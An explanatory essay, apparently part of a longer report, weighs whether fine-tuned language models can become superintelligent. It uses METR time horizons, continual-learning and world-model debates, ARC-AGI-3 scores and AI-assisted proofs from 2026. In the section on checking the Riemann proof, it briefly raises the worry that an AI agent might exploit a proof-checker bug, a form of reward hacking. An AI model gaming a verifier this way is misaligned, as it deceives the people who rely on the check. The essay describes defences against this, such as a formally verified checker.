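The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so total computation grows slightly faster than the number of steps. A system that can add votes as the task gets longer can keep its chance of success constant, whereas catching a fixed share of errors only delays failure. Computer memory and digital communication rely on error correction for much the same reason.

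As the chess example showed, voting can't correct shared mistakes. GPT-4.1 mini made some of these, since the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, both signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The result refutes the claim that errors must overwhelm any long sequence of model outputs, but it provides little evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to do. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. They designed the test to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. The cost would also have grown exponentially with the number of moves combined in each call, so the method depends on someone dividing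 the task into very small pieces.

### How long a task models can complete

The research group METR measures performance on tasks that are harder to divide. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR excludes jobs made up of many separate pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

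METR's results for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, don't fit the compounding-error formula. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had the same 50% chance of success on every task of this length, it would have succeeded every time or failed every time on only about 3% of them. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between tasks, not from random slips. This weakens LeCun's argument, but it also means that trying again would not have helped with the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

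Length isn't a reliable guide to difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR-style results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems, though difficulty did rise with length beyond that range. If errors accumulated at a steady rate, difficulty would have risen between 2 and 30 minutes as well.

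Time horizons have also grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

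In LeCun's formula, doubling the feasible task length means roughly halving the error rate, so the trend in feasible length implies that the error rate has been falling fast. A defender of the compounding-error argument could reply that success still falls as tasks get longer, though this is also true of people. The formula gives no reason why the error rate can't fall below some level or why systems can't repair the remaining errors. A sceptic would need one of these reasons to show that errors will stop language models short of superintelligence.

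The exact lengths are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks and had to estimate how long people would take on many of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

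Everyday work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons itself, but it has also found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

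One likely reason is that a system can repair only the errors it detects. When a program crashes or fails a test, an agent has evidence that something went wrong and can try again. A flawed research plan may produce no such evidence. METR's November update included more tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the earlier example, a model with 99% accuracy per step that catches only half of its errors has a 61% chance of completing 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of completing 1,000.

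## Frozen weights, world models and learning from experience

Once in use, a language model usually can't learn from a failed plan as a person can, because its developers freeze its weights before release. Three well-known critics argue that ordinary fine-tuning leaves out something intelligence requires. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models lack a goal in the world and the ability to keep learning from experience. LeCun thinks they lack a model that predicts how the physical world will respond to an action. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, thinks they are skilled at what they have practised but inefficient at learning anything new.

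Premise 5 is that nothing added to a language model can make up for what it lacks. These objections make that premise easier to test, because each critic names a missing part that developers can try to add.

### A goal and a reward

*强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板* (金, 2026) reports a July 2026 talk in which Sutton defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour. Sutton argued that language models are severely limited by this definition because they have no goal. They learn to behave as people do, with no reward to show whether an action turned out well, so they can't check facts for themselves.

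This is a fair description of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but RLVR does supply a reward. The talk itself cited AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, as evidence that learning from experience works. DeepMind built AlphaProof by pretraining a language model and then rewarding it for proofs that the Lean proof checker accepted. The reward allowed a system that started as a next-token predictor to learn from experience.

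Sutton's objection that learning stops at release is harder to answer. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton and his former student Javed base it on what they call the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent's knowledge will therefore always be a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

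They don't think generating more training data solves the problem. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. Engineers would have to learn a good deal about echolocation before they could write a useful simulation, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could work it out for itself. Javed doesn't object to pretraining or fine-tuning themselves, only to the learning stopping afterward.

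### Why developers freeze the weights

Developers could update a model after every conversation, but a naive update damages what the model already knows. This is called catastrophic forgetting. A tiny model with three weights shows how it happens. Suppose the model answers an old question by adding weights s and a, and a new question by adding s and b:

old answer = s + a = 1 + 1 = 2 (correct)

new answer = s + b = 1 + 0 = 1 (should be 3)

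Ordinary training changes s and b by the same amount, because both contributed equally to the error. s becomes 2 and b becomes 1, so the new answer is correct, but the old answer has changed from 2 to 3. In a large network, most weights contribute to many answers, as s does here.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes giving every weight its own step size, which determines how far that weight moves in response to an error. If s made 1% of the correction and b made 99%, they would become 1.02 and 1.98. The new answer would be 3, and the old one would be 2.02. It is easy to see in this example that s is the weight to protect, but in a real network the training algorithm has to learn which weights to protect.

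The other half of the proposal is an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which keeps adding new units with random weights for the network to learn with. Sutton's group published it in *Nature* in 2024, after testing it on image recognition and simulated walking. Nobody has shown that the two methods together prevent forgetting in a large language model. Javed thinks they could, but only in a model trained with them from the start, since an existing model hasn't learned its step sizes. Such a model could still predict tokens, so the proposal is more a reason to change how developers train language models than a reason to think that a token predictor can't keep learning.

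Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build a more ambitious system. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) describes the proposed design, called OaK (Options and Knowledge). An option is a way of behaving that brings about a result, such as walking to a door. The agent would choose its own subproblems, learn an option to solve each one, learn what each option leads to, and then plan in large steps. Sutton admits that nobody can build it yet and says that AGI may take another five, ten or even twenty years.

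### Learning with and without new weights

A language model's next action depends on its weights and on the text in front of it:

P(action | history, weights)

A system can therefore change its behaviour by changing either one. In 2026, most deployed systems changed only the history. They let the model use tools, added the results to its context and saved notes for later. The main methods compare as follows:

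| Method | What carries over | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in environments | The model's weights | Learning stops at release |
| Tools that return observations | Text in the context | The context has limited room |
| External memory | Notes, files and programs | The model has to record the right things and find them again |
| Batch updates after release | Weights shared by all users | Needs data from many users |
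| Test-time training | Usually nothing | The system discards the new weights after the task |

In the first method, developers let the model act over many turns, for example in a game or on a simulated computer, and reward it according to the outcome. This gives the model experience of acting and seeing what happens, but in situations the developers chose.

According to Javed, Cursor, a company that makes programming software, collects data from many users of its Tab and Composer models, then updates the weights on all of it in one batch. Updating on a large batch damages old knowledge less than updating on a single example. But Javed notes that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

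Test-time training updates a model's weights separately for each problem. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tried it on puzzles from Chollet's original ARC test. For each puzzle, they made extra examples by rotating and otherwise altering the ones provided, briefly fine-tuned a language model on them, and then had it answer. This made the model up to six times as accurate. But each puzzle started again from the same model, so what it learned from one puzzle didn't carry over to the next.

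A system can still accumulate knowledge in external memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that learns unfamiliar games without training any weights on them. It tests a guess about the rules by trying a few actions at a time, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files it can read after its context fills up.

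*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* includes the reply to Sutton that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes. This is right in principle. A computer's processor doesn't change when it runs a new program, and a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any computer. An agent with frozen weights could even write and run a program that trains another network.

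Whether notes work well enough in practice depends on what the model has to learn. Rules and facts are easy to write down, but many skills are not. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, then learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. Notes could not replace that practice. Javed also argues that new context only puts the model in a different state, to which it responds in ways it has already learned. A sceptic could accept what note-taking agents have achieved and still doubt that notes can produce abilities the frozen model isn't already equipped to use.

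### LeCun's missing model of the world

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now runs a company called AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he again called large language models a dead end. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) quotes his reason: he can't imagine a true agent that is unable to predict the consequences of its own actions, which it should learn to do by observing the world.

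One of LeCun's favourite arguments compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, and most of it concerns things that people seldom write down. But the comparison doesn't show that intelligence needs this much visual data. Children born blind receive far less of it and still become intelligent adults, though they do learn by touching things and moving around.

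LeCun doesn't want to predict video pixel by pixel either. A talk in September 2026, reported in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, described pixel prediction as the wrong problem. If someone knocks a glass off a table, nobody can predict where each splinter will land, but anyone can predict that the glass will break. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what will happen. Let x be the picture before an action a, and y the picture afterwards. An encoder f turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a predictor g tries to work out the second list from the first:

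loss = ‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

The encoder can leave out the splinters because the loss never compares pixels. But if f gave the same list for every picture, the prediction would always be right and the loss would be zero, even though the list contained no information about the picture. JEPA models therefore need some way to keep their summaries informative. To plan, the system tries possible actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

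V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was still there, showed that this can work on a small scale. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no data from. Whether the approach leads to general intelligence is much less clear. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI has $1.03 billion in funding, but that current models of this kind are still brittle, according to research from LeCun's own circle.

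LeCun's objection concerns what language models predict and what data they learn from. It doesn't support the claim that predictors can never grasp how things are, because JEPA also learns by prediction.

Sutton agrees that agents need to predict the results of their actions but thinks much of the field has the wrong kind of prediction in mind. He believes a world model should predict things such as whether taking a certain job would make someone happy, and that simulating low-level physics is far too narrow a goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 also quotes, complains that "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks. Any test of a world model therefore has to specify which part of the world the model should represent.

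### What tests of world models have found

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. The training text contained only the names of squares, not the board or the rules. The model's top choice was almost always a legal move.

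Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the state of the board in the model's activations. The probes misread 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. When they altered the activations to change the colour of a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that even a linear probe could read the board well if it distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. A model trained only on sequences of moves had thus formed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict moves.

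Experiments by Keyon Vafa and colleagues support the other side. In 2024 they trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave sensible routes between two places but, as 蒋 notes, did badly when they had to make a detour, which would have been easy with a good map.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested physics. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. According to Newton, the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is:

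F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter. To test whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. They got a different, physically meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. Some large language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to recover Newton's law when they had to predict forces from a few examples.

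Vafa and colleagues also revisited Othello and found that their models tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with Li's result. A probe trained on many labelled boards shows what information the activations contain, while Vafa's method shows which information the model relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. A model may encode most of the board and still generalise from a cruder description that was enough to predict moves.

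For superintelligence, that second ability matters more, because making discoveries means applying knowledge to new questions. But the orbit model is weak evidence about what fine-tuned language models can do. Its training data contained only positions, and predicting them doesn't require knowing about forces. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. A language model's training data also includes Newton's theory, and an agent can write a theory down, test it and revise it. Chollet's latest test measures something close to how well an agent does this on unfamiliar problems.

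### Chollet's test of learning new tasks

Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. A system can become highly skilled through extensive practice, as AlphaZero did by playing millions of games, and still be slow to learn another game. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their training covered the subject.

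Chollet proposes program synthesis as an alternative, in which a system searches for a short program that explains a few examples, with a neural network guiding the search. This approach can still use language models. Chollet and colleagues describe 2025 as the year of the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to a task, checks it and improves it, and a language model can generate the proposals.

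ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, form a theory of how the game works, and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that people can solve every game, and that about 500 members of the public provided a baseline for how many actions each level should take. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needed.

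When ARC-AGI-3 launched, leading models scored under 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, emphasises that the perfect score required the adapted setup.

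### Why the setup made such a difference

Both setups provide the same games and use the same weights, and they differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and the rest of its earlier reasoning disappears. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories to make room. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, at different settings for how much the model reasons, show how much this matters:

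| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the memory features on, while more reasoning generally helped with them off but still left performance far below the level reached with memory. Astra could evidently work out the games, but in the standard setup it often failed to retain what it had learned.

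The standard score is better evidence on the model question, and the adapted score is better evidence on the system question. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should succeed in the standard setup, which also tests every company's model the same way. But people taking the test could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapted setup may be the fairer comparison with them.

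Memory doesn't account for the whole improvement since March. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6's scores in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists that model at 7.78%, and even three times that would be only about 23%, so GPT-6 must have been much better at the games themselves.

Astra was also efficient in Chollet's sense, at least as ARC Prize measures it. With the adapted setup and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. The result is strong evidence against the claim that a system with frozen weights can't learn new tasks efficiently.

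Sutton claimed in the Sequoia Capital interview that no system in the field learns a model of its world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero had already done this for board games and Atari games by 2020. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the system discovers for itself, and Astra's play in these games is a better counterexample to that narrower claim. Astra invented a shorthand for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan several moves ahead. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and a model of the moving guards, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. The world model was in Astra's notes and programs, so testing only for a law inside the network would have missed it.

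A defender of Chollet's objection can reply that counting actions within a game leaves out the experience a model had beforehand. ARC Prize released a preview with playable games in July 2025, well before the full launch, so developers could have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The extent of such training is not public. If it explains most of the rise, the models may have become efficient learners of ARC-style games without becoming efficient learners in general. The models are also expensive to run. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's run with maximum reasoning and the adapted setup cost $17,332 in total.

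The games are also much simpler than the settings Sutton and LeCun have in mind. Their rules never change and the same action always has the same effect, so a player can discover that a theory is wrong in a few moves. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

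## What fine-tuned models had achieved by December 2026

Mathematics already offers a limited test of innovation. If a problem is truly open, no training text contains its solution, and a proof checker can determine whether a model's proof is correct. Between May and December 2026, systems built on fine-tuned language models solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

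### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, concerns how often prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below one million, while the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that, for all but fairly small x, the error in this estimate is always less than:

√x × ln(x) / 8π

For one million, the limit is about 550. The hypothesis itself is that the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

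No amount of calculation can settle the Riemann Hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros to check. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a February survey, describes a method that approximates the first 50 zeros using only the primes below 13, with errors as small as 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The approximations lie exactly on the critical line, but a true zero could still be very slightly off it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different methods that already worked together in a much simpler problem, and he found the right setting in which to imitate it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline in his note runs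 from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof is based on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, who settled a related problem using an expression that equals zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain would need √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to one million would need a thousand steps. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

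Claude had not always done so well. In August, Scientific American reported that an unreleased version had failed to prove the hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem, and that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Anthropic published a description of an earlier session in which one person talked to a coordinating copy of Claude for 54 hours over three days. The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It gave written briefs to other copies, which had to test their arguments on control cases, such as a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that also "proves" the false version must contain a mistake. This is a small example of a system looking for its own errors on an unsolved problem, since the check doesn't require knowing whether the hypothesis is true.

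### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found no errors in its 175,187 modules and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

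A formal proof can also be valid but prove the wrong statement. In this case, the right statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.

The remaining worry was that the checker might have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people using AI found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026. Some mathematicians wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, which would be a form of reward hacking. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being told to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof, as did several other checkers.

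A version with only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### A counterexample that nobody had written

The invariant subspace problem is easier to explain, and people contributed less to its solution. It concerns linear operators, which are rules that move every point in a space while respecting addition and scaling. For example:

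T(x, y) = (2x + y, x + 2y)

This rule sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (2, 2) to (6, 6), so points on the diagonal line stay on it, which makes the line an invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that every linear operator on a finite-dimensional complex space has an invariant line like this one, which lets mathematicians break complicated operators into simpler pieces.

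The open question was whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, where a point is an endless list of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. Mathematicians call this a Hilbert space. Take the shift operator:

S(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = (0, x₁, x₂, …)

It keeps no line in place, but it does have invariant subspaces. Any list that starts with 0 goes to another list that starts with 0, so those lists form one. A counterexample would need an operator with no invariant subspace at all, apart from the single point zero and the whole space. (The subspace also has to be closed, meaning that it includes every point its members come arbitrarily close to.)

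This is a severe requirement. Pick any starting point x except zero, and apply the operator repeatedly:

x, T(x), T(T(x)), …

For every x, combinations of these points must come as close as you like to every point in the space. If they don't for some x, the points they do approach form an invariant subspace. The shift fails this requirement because combinations built from a list that starts with 0 never come close to (1, 0, 0, …).

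On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released an operator that meets the requirement, together with a proof in Lean. An internal Claude model had found it. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran three checkers on it. It also removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false, and Lean correctly rejected the proof. The proof is under 4,000 lines, much shorter than the Riemann proof. The mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published a step-by-step explanation of it for human readers.

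This result went beyond recombining known text. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces in other infinite-dimensional spaces, which have a notion of length but not necessarily of angle. Their papers offered techniques, but no operator that worked in a Hilbert space. Two manuscripts from 2023, one of them by Enflo, claimed to prove that no such operator exists. A model that only reproduced what experts had written might therefore have given the wrong answer. A plausible combination of the older constructions would also have been useless if it failed at a single starting point.

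### Two results in computer science

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP settle a question from the late 1970s about how hard certain formulas are to calculate. For a square table with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, two such formulas are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a 20 × 20 table, both formulas have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no such shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

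Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, each with a Lean version. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), describes both as AI-written, though how much people guided the work is less clear than for the Riemann proof. The result has to rule out every possible method of calculation, including those nobody has thought of, so copying known methods could not have been enough.

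Aaronson also discusses a paper that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on the same day. It gives a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The task is like connecting a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given a list of possible cables between them and the cost of each. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time is proportional to the length of the list, but it relied on random choices. The new algorithm matches that running time without randomness, which had been an open problem for decades. Khanna and colleagues write that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas, and that they verified, simplified and clarified the work. People therefore did the checking in this case, unlike in the other three.

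### The deflationary reading

One possible objection to these results is that people contributed to them. Alpöge, an expert number theorist, chose the approach that led to the Riemann proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that the company then corrected its announcement to acknowledge Spanish researchers' contribution. The headline includes a quoted claim that the method was theirs.

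Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) notes that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them were already in earlier papers. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October and withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. About 38 of 290 accompanying computer-checked files did not state the theorem that the paper claimed.

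The length of a model's output doesn't show that it is original either. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The work was extraordinary, but Andrew Wiles had published the proof in 1995, and Claude's task was to put a known argument into a form that a computer could check.

Together, these points suggest that a model has learned more techniques than any person, tries combinations of them very quickly, and keeps whatever passes an automatic check. On this reading, 2026 brought many results that mathematicians would have found themselves given enough time, and the public sees the successes but few of the failed attempts.

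Much of this probably describes the systems correctly, but it gives the sceptic little support. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Tao saying in March that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. Alpöge's account fits the second description. If finding such a connection is only recombination, then so is much of the best human mathematics, and "it only recombines" no longer implies a limit at the human level. The verifier also doesn't explain how a model proposes something worth verifying, because a checker can reject bad proofs of the Riemann hypothesis forever without a good one turning up.

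De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object on different grounds. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight, so what Claude produced is not really a proof. This is a serious claim about what mathematics is for, but the standard definition of superintelligence concerns performance, and a system could outperform every mathematician without giving them any insight. Human experts have also managed to understand some of the new results, including, by October, an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

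### Training that the companies keep secret

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed how it trained the models behind the four results. Outsiders don't know what mathematics the pretraining text contained, how much RLVR the models received, whether that training used proof checkers, or how many attempts failed before one succeeded. Anthropic identifies the model behind the invariant subspace result only as an internal research model.

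A little evidence suggests that such models aren't always built for a single subject. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes work by another internal research model, or possibly the same one, which the company calls general-purpose. In just under four weeks, it rewrote more than 30 programs that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules, and made them about four times as fast on average.

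The results are therefore good evidence on the system question but weaker evidence on the model question, because nobody outside the companies can tell how much came from the weights and how much from repeated attempts, checkers and, in the Riemann case, a gifted collaborator.

### Where progress is weaker

Even in mathematics, AI has not always brought new ideas. Elliptic curves are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution to this equation is x = 3, y = 5, from which a simple geometric construction produces another, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and then infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions of this kind needed to generate essentially all its fractional solutions, which is 1 for this curve. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*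 (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Setting records with a 20-year-old method is close to what the deflationary reading would predict.

Fine-tuned models also made mistakes on everyday questions. Before the American elections in November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots on practical voting questions. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated, including one in ten of ChatGPT's and one in three of Claude's. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the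 ordinary website. Election offices publish this information, so a model with the same name as one that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis could evidently still be less reliable than a careful person who looked up the answers.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. One would expect such a gap from methods that rely on verifiers both for rewards and for catching mistakes.

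Fine-tuned models also succeeded outside mathematics, as in Anthropic's work on biology programs. The results there are easy to measure, since anyone can time a program and compare its output with the original's. Companies can also pay to make a task easier to check. As part of the same project, Anthropic announced a competition that will test more than 5,000 protein designs in a laboratory.

There are few measurements of how well models do whole pieces of work, including choosing what to do, rather than just answering a question someone else has formulated. Most of these measurements rely on expert judgement. Models did badly in two of them, Epoch AI's work tests and METR's test-design task, but the judgements came from small groups of people at organisations that study AI, so they may not represent other kinds of work.

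Mowshowitz describes a poor forecast by a Claude model. Asked for the chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved within 40 days, the model gave 0.05% and called any forecast above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Among other mistakes, it had failed to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. A single forecast can't establish how well calibrated a model is, but this much confidence was hard to justify on any view of the evidence. People also forecast badly. Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

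### The record against the definition

Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains of interest, and by December 2026 the record across them was very uneven:

| Domain | Evidence | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems with checkable solutions | The four results of November and December | Ahead of the best people on these problems, though others remain open |
| Learning unfamiliar computer games | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | More efficient than the median person, no comparison with the best |
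| Self-contained software tasks | METR's time horizons | About even odds on tasks that take an expert a working week |
| Everyday facts | The voting test | Behind a careful person who looks up the answer |
| Open-ended professional work | Epoch AI's work tests | Behind competent staff |
| Political strategy, leadership, deciding which questions are worth asking | Almost none | Unknown |

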